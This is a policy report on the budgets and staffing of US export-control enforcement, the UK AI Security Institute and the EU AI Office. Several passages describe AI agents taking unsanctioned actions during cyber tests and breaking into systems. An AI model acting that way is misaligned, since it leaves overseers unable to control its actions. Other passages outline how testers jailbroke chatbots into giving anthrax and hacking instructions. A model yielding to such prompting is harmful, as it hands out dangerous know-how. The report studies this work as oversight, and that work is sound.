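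In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, up from 1,509 in 2023. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. Officers posted abroad carried out about 88 per cent of all the checks, or roughly 1,620.

Sources differ on the number of those officers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 11 in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and still had about 11 in September 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Wish List Includes More Agents Overseas, Better Analytical Tools, Official Says* (2024). Kessler testified that there were 25 enforcement officials overseas and asked for 65. A BIS web page lists 11 officer posts. The page may be out of date, or some of the 25 posts may be new and unfilled.

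The fiscal 2025 total works out to 147 checks per officer, or about three a week, if there were 11 officers, and 65 per officer if there were 25. At those rates, 65 officers would make between 4,200 and 9,600 checks a year.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) says that officers check less than 1 per cent of exported items. BIS replied, fairly, that most American exports fall outside its authority and that many, such as farm goods, pose no risk. A narrower comparison is between the 1,786 checks made after shipment and the 30,500 licence applications, or one check for every 17 applications. But a single licence can cover many shipments, and BIS also checks goods that need no licence, so the share of licensed shipments checked must be smaller.

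Writing in 2025 for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist gave the main independent estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, but their range ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand because so little is known outside the smuggling networks.

One criminal case gives a rough check on the middle estimate. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers made by the American company Super Micro to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. Assuming a server with eight chips costs $250,000, that sum would buy 10,000 servers, or 80,000 chips. The defendants have not been convicted, and the scheme may have run for more than a year, but a single case of this size makes the estimate believable.

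At the fiscal 2025 rate, BIS would need more than five years to make 10,000 checks of any kind, though one visit can cover a whole data centre. The BIS page lists only one officer for Southeast Asia, in Singapore. Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025) describes a bill to add more officers. According to the bill, dozens of countries have no officer assigned to them.

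More officers would help less if BIS sent them to the wrong places. The inspector general examined checks related to Russia and Belarus from fiscal 2022 and 2023. Eight specialists chose the targets by searching millions of shipping records by hand and keeping spreadsheets. One looked at shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. None did a formal risk assessment.

Of the 676 checks, officers rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. Most of the nearly 20 per cent without a favourable rating were visits that officers could not complete, though BIS cites the whole figure as proof that the checks work. BIS never put 15 of the 94 unverified parties on its internal watch list, and it took almost two years to add another. The audit did not cover AI chips, but the weaknesses lie in the general system for choosing and recording checks. An audit in 2020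 had found several of the same faults. BIS accepted most of the new recommendations and said that better analytical tools were on the way, "pending available funding".

### Investigations and fines

BIS also employs special agents, who can investigate crimes and make arrests. In fiscal 2025 its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions, and BIS completed 53 civil cases. It detained 705 shipments and seized 232. The enforcement unit had 247 funded posts in fiscal 2024, counting analysts and officers abroad as well as agents.

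Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told House appropriators in April that fines would cover the cost of new agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, a legal commentary on the request, counts 290 new agents in it and quotes him as saying that agents bring in 3 to 10 times their cost each year. Total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025.

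The fines are a weak basis for a staffing plan, though, because a few cases supply most of the money. BIS imposed $108 million in civil penalties in 2025, including $95 million on Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software. In 2026 a settlement with Applied Materials brought in $252 million, almost all of the civil penalties for the first half of the fiscal year. Doubling the number of agents would not necessarily double the fines, because most of the money depends on finding violators able to pay such large sums.

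The rise is also weak evidence about the staff of 2025. BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, according to the inspector general, so many of the cases that ended in 2025 probably began around 2021. On that timetable, agents hired in 2027 would close their first cases in 2031 or 2032.

### Filling 370 new posts

At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of BIS's 585 funded posts (9 per cent) were vacant. There is less evidence for 2025 and 2026. Miller & Chevalier report turnover but give no number, while BIS says it is rapidly adding enforcement staff in 2026. Both can be true if new agents are arriving while experienced licensing officers leave.

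The enforcement unit would have to add 370 posts to a base of 299. BIS previously used emergency money for Ukraine to hire 16 agents, six analysts and two officers abroad, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). The new request is 15 times that number. New officers abroad also need an embassy posting and the host government's agreement before they can inspect anything. If the money arrives in the spring of 2027, BIS is unlikely to fill most of the posts before the fiscal year ends.

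### Weights and networks

Export officers can look for a missing server, but they cannot see someone copy a model's weights over a network. BIS has some power over weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. A year later, Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A licence requirement gives a company a legal reason to protect its weights but does not provide staff to defend its computers.

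Protecting model weights falls mainly to the developers, with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA collects foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. In 2023 it set up an AI Security Center to study threats to AI systems and share what it learns with industry. In 2024 the centre, CISA and foreign partners published guidance that covers the protection of weights, but private developers do not have to follow it.

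Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, gave both agencies more work on the Treasury's cybersecurity clearinghouse (due by 2 July) and on the classified testing of models (due by 1 August). The order thus gave the Treasury a leading role in AI security, although most of the government's technical staff in that field work elsewhere.

The order provided no money for these tasks. It came eight months into fiscal 2026 and about two months after the fiscal 2027 budget request, so the agencies had to start with staff and money that Congress had provided for other purposes.

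This was hardest for CISA, which helps companies and local governments defend power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure. It had about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 and about 2,400 by the end of the year, so it took on the June order with roughly 30 per cent fewer people than 18 months earlier. The administration's request for fiscal 2026 would have cut its budget by about $495 million, to about $2.4 billion.

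CISA also reportedly still had no access to Claude Mythos Preview weeks after Anthropic released it in April. CISA warns hospitals about new methods of attack, so it needs to know what such a model can do. Without access, it must rely on what the developer or another agency tells it. The staff cuts may have made CISA slower to ask for access, but access depends mainly on decisions by the developer and the administration, so a larger budget might not have solved the problem.

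Nobody outside the government can make the same calculation for the NSA, because the government publishes total intelligence spending but not the amounts for the NSA or its AI Security Center. If the NSA had moved 100 people to testing frontier models, at the $250,000 per post assumed earlier, it would be spending $25 million a year, two and a half times the appropriation for the public testing centre, and no public budget would show it. It could equally have assigned a dozen people who already had other jobs. Public figures also distort the overall picture, because they include the cuts at CISA but would omit any growth at the NSA.

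### Why chips drew more money than testing

The administration asked for $215 million more for BIS, nearly 13 times the additional $17 million it sought for testing frontier models. But the testing centre's budget would grow faster in proportion, nearly tripling while BIS's would not quite double. Part of the dollar gap therefore reflects the different starting sizes of the two offices. BIS has 299 enforcement posts and can plausibly ask for 370 more, but a centre of perhaps 50 people could not.

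Officials most often give rivalry with China as the reason for the spending. In 2025 David Peters, the enforcement chief at BIS, told Congress that the risks to American technology had "never been higher", according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*, the majority's summary of the fiscal 2026 act, lists export controls under countering China. A letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which also lobbied for the testing centre, cited "intensifying strategic competition" in support of the BIS request. The rivalry explains why politicians of both parties will support the spending, but not why the large requests began in 2025, because it was already intense when BIS's budget stayed flat in fiscal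 2024 and 2025.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is also only a partial explanation, because it had been in force for seven years before the first large budget request. Under the act, BIS has agents, penalties and a permanent task, so appropriators can add money without first settling what the agency is for. Congress is still debating that question for the testing centre.

Visible smuggling cases cannot explain that first request either, because the administration asked for $303 million in May 2025, two months before the Cadence settlement and ten months before the Super Micro indictment. The cases better explain the change in the Senate, whose appropriators offered BIS 70 per cent of the request in July 2025 and 92 per cent of a much larger one in November 2026. Both big settlements, the indictment and Lutnick's argument that agents pay for themselves came between those two offers.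 The summer's AI incidents also fell in that period, so the cases may not fully explain the increase.

The reason does not seem to be a desire to spare American companies. Testing can delay their products, but chip controls also reduce their sales, and BIS imposed its two largest recent fines on American firms.

BIS can also show appropriators what their funding produced, because seizures, convictions and fines are easy to count, even when they are a poor measure of how many chips got through. The testing centre's equivalent would be a published report on a dangerous flaw, but the administration has not let it publish one since June.

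## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) still publishes its findings, unlike its American counterpart. It began with £100 million that the government committed in April 2023, when Britain had no office able to test frontier AI. That June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, launched the Frontier AI Taskforce to build a research team inside government. The task force became the AI Safety Institute in time for the international summit that Britain hosted in November. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and a ministerial statement from that month, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), links its work to national security.

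### From a starting fund to an annual budget

The institute received a regular budget in the multi-year Spending Review of June 2025, which gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which then included the institute, published the yearly figures in October (DSIT, 2025).

| Financial year (April to March) | Status | The institute's funding |
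|---|---|---|
| From 2023/24 | Committed in April 2023 | £100 million in total |
| 2025/26 | Planned | £66 million |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned | £60 million a year |
| No period given | Announced in October 2026 | A further £120 million |

DSIT warned that final spending might not match its plans. It gave a single figure for the institute, without dividing it among staff, computing and grants. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*, the government announced up to £8.5 million in research grants in May 2024, under a programme that the institute would direct. By June 2026 the institute put its grant funding at more than £15 million. Both figures are programme totals, so they don't show how much the institute gives in grants each year.

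The institute probably gets much of its computing from outside this budget. Its website lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, in the AI Research Resource and the national supercomputing programme. That sum is the value of the whole programme, and the institute shares the machines with other researchers.

The 2025 plan cut the institute's funding from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million a year, a fall of 9 per cent, although DSIT described the money as enough to "maintain current operations". At 3 per cent inflation, £60 million in 2029/30 would be worth about £53 million in 2025/26 prices, a real cut of 19 per cent. DSIT's total research budget was due to grow in real terms over the same years. In June 2026 the institute's website still advertised £66 million a year, although the plan for that year was £60 million.

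Four days before the Budget of 28 October 2026, the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for this money, although it spreads another institute's funding over three years. If the £120 million covers the last three years of the existing plan, the budget will rise to £100 million a year. If the institute has to spend it all in 2027/28, its budget will rise to £180 million that year and then return to £60 million, which would be a poor basis for permanent posts.

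The Spending Review predated all the warnings of 2026, so the £120 million is the first British funding for the institute that could be a response to them. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report, mentions the funding alongside the summer's security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. It also mentions that governments and companies shut down websites on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, but that was only two days before the announcement, too late to have prompted it. The industry body techUK says in *Budget Bytes* (2026) that it had also asked for more money for the institute, so the incidents may not have been the only reason. Still, the Treasury added the money about three and a half months after the attack on Hugging Face, without waiting for the next spending review.

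### How it hired quickly

The task force had 14 researchers in 2023, according to a ministerial answer republished on Parallel Parliament. By May 2024 the institute had just over 30 staff in London and planned to open an office in San Francisco, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The 2024 figure may cover all staff, which would mean the institute added about 15 people a month, or only technical staff, which would mean that group tripled in 15 months.

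Growth has slowed since then. The institute counted "100+" technical staff in June 2026, perhaps only a few more than ten months earlier, as expected from a budget meant to hold it steady.

The government made the early growth possible by setting up the task force without waiting for a law and giving it unusual freedom over recruitment. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, told Transformer that this let it work like "great startups within government". The institute can pay more than typical civil service posts and, for many technical roles, employ people of nearly any nationality. Its public profile gives no salary bands, hiring times or turnover, so the headcounts are the best evidence that this approach worked.

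Higher pay cannot fully explain the institute's recruitment, because technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. The institute could also offer work on unreleased models and the chance to work with well-known colleagues. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led a governance team at OpenAI. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' protections, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

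Support from the prime minister's office also helped. Leung also advised the prime minister on AI, so researchers could expect somebody in power to hear about their results. This support survived when Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, but his reorganisation was disruptive. He abolished DSIT on his first day and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. In Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Hogarth warns that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations.

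The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* describes the move as part of a plan to run AI strategy from the centre of government, with a new AI Taskforce close to the prime minister. In September the government made Jade Leung vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). At the same time, the American centre's senior staff were about to move closer to the president, but the British institute kept publishing after its move.

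The institute's £66 million in 2025/26, including computing and grants, was about £264,000 for each of its 250 staff. If the new money does come to £40 million a year, it would support about 150 more people at that average, and hiring them would test whether the institute can still recruit at its earlier pace.

### What the money bought

The institute published its first test results in May 2024, covering five models that were already public. All five remained highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its protections. None could complete long tasks without human help.

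By 2026 developers were giving the institute their models before release. A minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute published its results on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. It also found the vulnerabilities mentioned earlier, which OpenAI and Anthropic listed in their system cards.

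Satariano and Mozur's *مختبر بريطاني متطور يرصد المخاطر الكامنة في الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the Arabic version of their New York Times report, describes how the staff find such weaknesses. Four experts asked a chatbot in various ways for instructions to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. On another occasion, Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from the latest version of ChatGPT. The team passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the weaknesses and report back. The institute has found serious weaknesses in every leading model it has tested, so its work has not yet led developers to build protections that withstand its attacks.

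The institute also measures what models can do. In April 2026 ministers wrote to British businesses about Mythos and cited the institute's finding that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, Quinn reported for the technology news site DIGIT. The institute later found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

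On 4 August the institute reported a different kind of cyber test, which measured whether AI agents stay within their instructions. Agents given tasks that involved finding vulnerabilities took 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, according to an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, titled *Politico*, about a later dispute over access. Calculating a failure rate for Mythos 5 would also require the number of runs it made.

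The cost of that test is not public, but it can be roughly estimated. Suppose five people spent four weeks designing the tasks, running them and reading the records of what the agents did. At the $250,000 (about £188,000) a post assumed earlier, and 220 working days a year, their 100 days of work would cost about £85,000. Computing would cost as much as staff if each run used about £700 of it. Under these assumptions, staff are likely to be the larger expense, because somebody has to read long records and judge whether an odd step broke the rules. A test with thousands of long runs could cost far more in computing than in staff time.

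### One-eighth or six times

The two published comparisons with the American centre differ mainly because they use different figures for its funding. The Associated Press based its ratio of one-eighth on the $10 million appropriation, while Transformer based its "almost six times" on $15 million, which includes part of the loan.

The two reports probably used different British figures too. Satariano and Mozur convert £360 million to about $480 million, a rate of $1.33 to the pound. The table uses that rate for both British budgets.

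| British budget | In dollars | Compared with $10 million | Compared with $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60 million (planned, 2026/27) | $80 million | 8.0 times | 5.3 times |
| £66 million (planned, 2025/26) | $88 million | 8.8 times | 5.9 times |

The ratio of one-eighth matches £60 million for the British institute and $10 million for the American centre, while "almost six times" matches £66 million and $15 million. The one-eighth ratio is the better comparison of regular budgets for 2026, because the American centre may have to repay its loan. Neither ratio counts Britain's public computing, so both probably understate the difference in resources.

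The £360 million in Satariano and Mozur's report is much larger because it must be a total for several years. DSIT's plans for the five years to 2029/30 total only £306 million. The report compares the £360 million with the $10 million that the American centre was to receive in one year, which could suggest that Britain spends 48 times as much. Its figure of about 100 employees looks like a count of technical staff alone.

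The difference in staff, more than three to one by Transformer's count, is smaller than the difference in money. The British institute spends some of its money on grants to outside researchers.

### Access by permission

The institute tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so developers can withhold access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the institute first. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*. Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the United States. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

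Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request became public the week Burnham was at the United Nations proposing a leading role for the institute in AI safety.

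On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them, so it is unclear whether the institute was testing the models that the White House had wanted withheld. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him saying that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

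Britain has no major frontier developer of its own, so a larger budget would not have prevented any of this. The institute can still test open-weight models without anyone's permission, and its results suggest that these reach cyber abilities similar to those of the most capable closed models within months. Testing them would give Britain some warning, but only after the closed models were in use.

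The institute has no statutory powers, though a law could require developers to submit their models. In July 2025, a minister was asked whether the government would grant the institute such powers and replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Regulation at the point of use works for a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, but it would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a developer's own evaluation. In a letter of 4 September, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), science committee chair Chi Onwurah asks Narayan whether voluntary commitments are still sufficient after that attack.

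The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds has argued that the institute's early testing did not stop the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. The example is a little unfair to the institute, whose research focuses on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Her broader point is stronger, because the institute could not have blocked the release even if it had predicted the images. Just before she spoke, the minister said new legislation lets the government bring unregulated chatbots under the rules on illegal content.

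One argument for keeping the testers separate from any regulator is that companies may show more to researchers who help them fix problems than to officials who can fine them. But that cooperation did not protect the institute's access in September. Mandatory testing would give the institute a firmer claim to access, although a British law might not be enough if the US government forbade an American company to share a model.

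Narayan's October plans do not include mandatory testing. He proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. He also said that Britain could develop ways to verify that AI systems comply with rules. The Budget gave £40 million to a separate National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents caused by AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The institute will therefore remain mainly a research and testing body.

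Parliament has had trouble questioning the institute. In the letter *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair (Byrne, 2026) complains to de Zoete that a request to meet the institute in July went unconfirmed until September. The institute then offered a date when MPs would be away.

The institute's dependence on spending reviews is a less serious weakness than its dependence on permission to test models. It had a full budget during the weeks when it could not test Mythos 5.1 before release. Its funding is planned until 2030, whereas the American centre needs a new appropriation each year. DSIT reserved the right to move money between programmes, and a future government could cut the total, but the Treasury has already added money between reviews.

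## The European AI Office

The European AI Office can compel developers to hand over what the British institute can only request. It gained this power on 2 August 2026, before the European Commission had hired all the staff it wanted for the work. The Commission set up the Office in 2024 within DG CONNECT, its digital policy department, to carry out the AI Act. Besides frontier AI, the Act covers banned uses of AI, high-risk systems and the labelling of deepfakes. The Office also has units for robotics, health and innovation policy, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, so only part of it deals with frontier AI.

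### Duties and powers

Since August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model has had to document certain information for regulators and for companies that build on the model, put in place a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also address large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents among the risks.

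The Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers that followed, which escalate in steps. The Office can first require documents and information from a provider. If the answers are insufficient, or a panel of scientific experts raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. It can then order the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A provider may avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

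The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion.

These powers came too late for the release of Mythos Preview in April and took effect about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a Polish member of the European Parliament that access to models would become mandatory in August, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Until then, the EU depended on developers to offer access, as Anthropic did to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports DG CONNECT.

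### How many people do this work

Reports of the Office's size differ because they count different groups of staff at different times.

| Date | Whole Office | Safety unit | Compliance unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| About September 2025 | More than 125 | Not given | Not given |
| Between April and July 2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 | Not given |
| 28 July 2026 | Not given | 36 | Not given |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | 38 | 34 |
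| About 2 August 2026 | Not given | 71 with compliance | 71 with safety |

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives the fullest staff count, which is for 30 July and came from a Commission official. Transformer published the figure of 125 in 2025, but the Commission's website still displayed it after May 2026, so sources still cite it as current.

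The safety unit's figures are harder to reconcile. Virkkunen told Parliament that it had over 40 people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models, presumably the same one. A few people may have left, or Virkkunen may have counted some who work there without holding one of its posts. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined 71 for the two units, only one fewer than their total on 30 July.

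The two units therefore make up about half of the Office. At most 72 people supervise general-purpose models, because the compliance unit also deals with other parts of the Act and its lawyers help to write guidelines and secondary legislation. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that wants stronger enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement, which is close to the size of either unit alone.

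The Commission has proposed 38 more employees for enforcement. Its recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), estimates about 40 openings in the same two units over 2027. These are probably the same posts with the number rounded, so adding the two figures would count them twice. If the Commission fills all 38 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 110 people. The German MEP Axel Voss argued in December 2024 that they needed at least 200. The advocacy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models.

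### €46.5 million, for an unstated period

The only widely circulated published figure for the Office's total budget is €46.5 million, which Transformer took from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. Transformer's article compares this with the British institute's starting fund but does not make clear whether the €46.5 million is also a starting sum or an annual budget.

Assuming pay and overheads of €150,000 a person, which is not an official rate, 145 staff would cost about €22 million a year. If the €46.5 million is an annual budget, more than half would be left for testing, computing and outside contracts, but if it is a one-off sum, it would cover just over two years of payroll and nothing else.

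The Office can reduce its own testing work by appointing outside evaluators. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by the end of July, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. But panel members have other jobs, and Christoph warns that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The Office also needs its own specialists to decide what an outside team should test and whether the results justify an order against a company.

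Funding for the 38 new posts depends on the EU's 2027 budget. On 11 November, Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal with total commitments of €199.7 billion, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026). Parliament adopted the budget on 25 November by 406 votes to 184, with 69 abstentions, according to Votemap's *Final vote on the EU budget for 2027*. Neither summary mentions the AI Office, so funding for the posts remains unconfirmed.

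The recruitment notice lets the Commission postpone or stop hiring depending on the outcome of that budget and the next seven-year budget, which starts in 2028. The Commission wants 2,500 more technology specialists across EU authorities for that seven-year period, according to heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU*. The Commission says an earlier 5 per cent staff cut limited its ability to respond to urgent needs. The AI Office would have to compete with other departments for any increase.

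### Why hiring is slow

In 2025 the Office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. Seven months after that deadline it had 145. The shortfall predates the 2027 budget, so it was probably caused more by recruitment and departures than by a lack of approved posts.

The selection procedure is slow. Candidates for the new posts must register in a database run by EPSO, the EU's recruitment office, and separately tell the AI Office that they are interested. When a vacancy arises, the Office searches the database and may invite the best-matching candidates to a multiple-choice test and an interview. Passing the test does not guarantee an offer. Selected candidates must also have a medical check, according to the European Commission's *MAKE A DIFFERENCE* (2026), an advertisement for a legal officer. Responses to the larger call were due by 8 September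 2026, but the jobs will open throughout 2027, so some candidates could wait more than 15 months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, told Transformer that potential recruits had taken other jobs while waiting.

The search for a lead scientific adviser, who would direct the scientific side of testing, took even longer. The Office advertised the post in late 2024. In May 2025 an official told Euronews (2025) that recruitment was still under way, and the post was still empty that September. The Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, at the end of July 2026, about 19 months after applications closed. The Office's safety unit also had no head for much of 2025.

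Contract agents start on a one-year contract, with nine months of probation. The Commission can extend the contract to a maximum of six years in total. An engineer may accept these terms for a period of public service, but they are a poor offer for someone moving a family to Brussels. The six-year limit also means that staff who know a long investigation could leave before the courts have finished with the case.

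Pay makes hiring harder. Job postings in 2025 offered lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, said these would be good salaries in almost any sector except AI. The Commission sets each person's grade and step based on their previous professional experience, so a manager cannot simply match a company's offer. Britain gave its institute more freedom over pay.

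Contract agents must be EU citizens and speak two of the EU's official languages, one of them thoroughly. The citizenship rule excludes most of the people who have built frontier models in California or London. There is also informal pressure to balance nationalities, which András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, described to Transformer as an implicit political desire rather than a rule. The legal officer advertisement encourages applicants from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, but it reserves no posts for them and states that selection will be on merit. A manager may still hesitate over a shortlist from one country.

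At least two staff members left the Office for the British institute in 2025. In a safety unit of about 40, two departures could remove most of the expertise on one kind of risk. The Office has also recruited people from the institute, including Friederike Grosse-Holz, and it hired Simon Möller from Google. Some specialists evidently value enforcing a law enough to accept the Office's conditions.

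Raising salaries alone would not solve these problems, because the Office could still lose willing candidates during a long selection process or have to reject them for lacking the required citizenship. Shortening the process would probably help soonest, and it would require neither more money nor a change to the citizenship rule.

### The first requests for information

The Office used its new powers within a month of gaining them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is more likely to be right, since his firm represents providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

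One set of requests concerned safety and security, including outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, though Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office.

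The paperwork is probably manageable, given the number of companies. If a lawyer and a technical specialist each spent ten working days on every copyright reply, thirty replies would take 600 days, or just under three FTEs at 220 working days a year. If ten developers also sent safety replies that took 60 days each, the total would rise to between five and six FTEs, about 8 per cent of the two units' staff. Even if these guesses are too low by half, the Office has enough staff to read the replies.

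Contested cases would need far more staff. Two investigations with eight people each would occupy 22 per cent of the two units' staff, perhaps for years. Regular testing would be harder still, because the safety unit has less than half as many people as the British institute has technical staff, and they must also work on enforcement. The unit could evaluate a few models in depth, but probably not every major release.

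The same units also have other work. The Office has opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblower reports, and concerns from companies that build on other firms' models. It also oversees AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office plans to recruit operations specialists to sort incoming messages and track missed deadlines, which suggests it expects a lot of correspondence.

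### The Digital Services Act and its fee

The Commission has done similar work under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The main duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed, but none led to a fine in the first year. According to Christoph, the Commission's DSA team had more staff than the AI Office has and had experience from years of competition cases. The AI Office may therefore move more slowly in its first year, even if it is equally willing to act.

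The two teams' work overlaps. In January 2026, before the AI Office could enforce anything, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to investigate X over sexualised images generated by Grok.

The older law also has its own source of funding. Under Article 43, the Commission charges the largest platforms and search engines an annual supervisory fee, based on its estimated costs and on how many people use each service. The fee cannot exceed 0.05 per cent of a provider's worldwide net income in the previous year, so a company with €20 billion in net income would pay at most €10 million. At the €150,000 a person assumed above, the 38 new posts would cost €5.7 million a year, which one such company's fee could cover without reaching the cap.

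The AI Act has no such fee for supervising general-purpose models. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act included a charge to providers for testing certain high-risk systems before sale, but this would pay for individual tests, not a permanent staff. Copying the platform fee exactly would let loss-making developers pay nothing, however capable their models, because the fee's limit is based on net income. A limit based on turnover or spending on computing would avoid this.

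### The Commission's answer to its critics

Just before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet argued that the first three to six months would shape enforcement for years, and that a small staff should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained that Europe had stayed silent after the attack on Hugging Face.

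A Commission official replied that the Office would keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers while monitoring the market and concerns raised by national regulators and citizens. The official pointed to the 145 staff and the proposal for 38 more. Virkkunen had earlier told Parliament that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That is a fair answer to the charge that the Office lacks expertise, but it does not address whether 38 people are enough.

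The Commission also has political reasons for caution. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". More investigators could help the Commission prepare cases that are easier to defend, but they would not remove Trump's threat.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their AI agents over the summer. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. It sent each developer two requests and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

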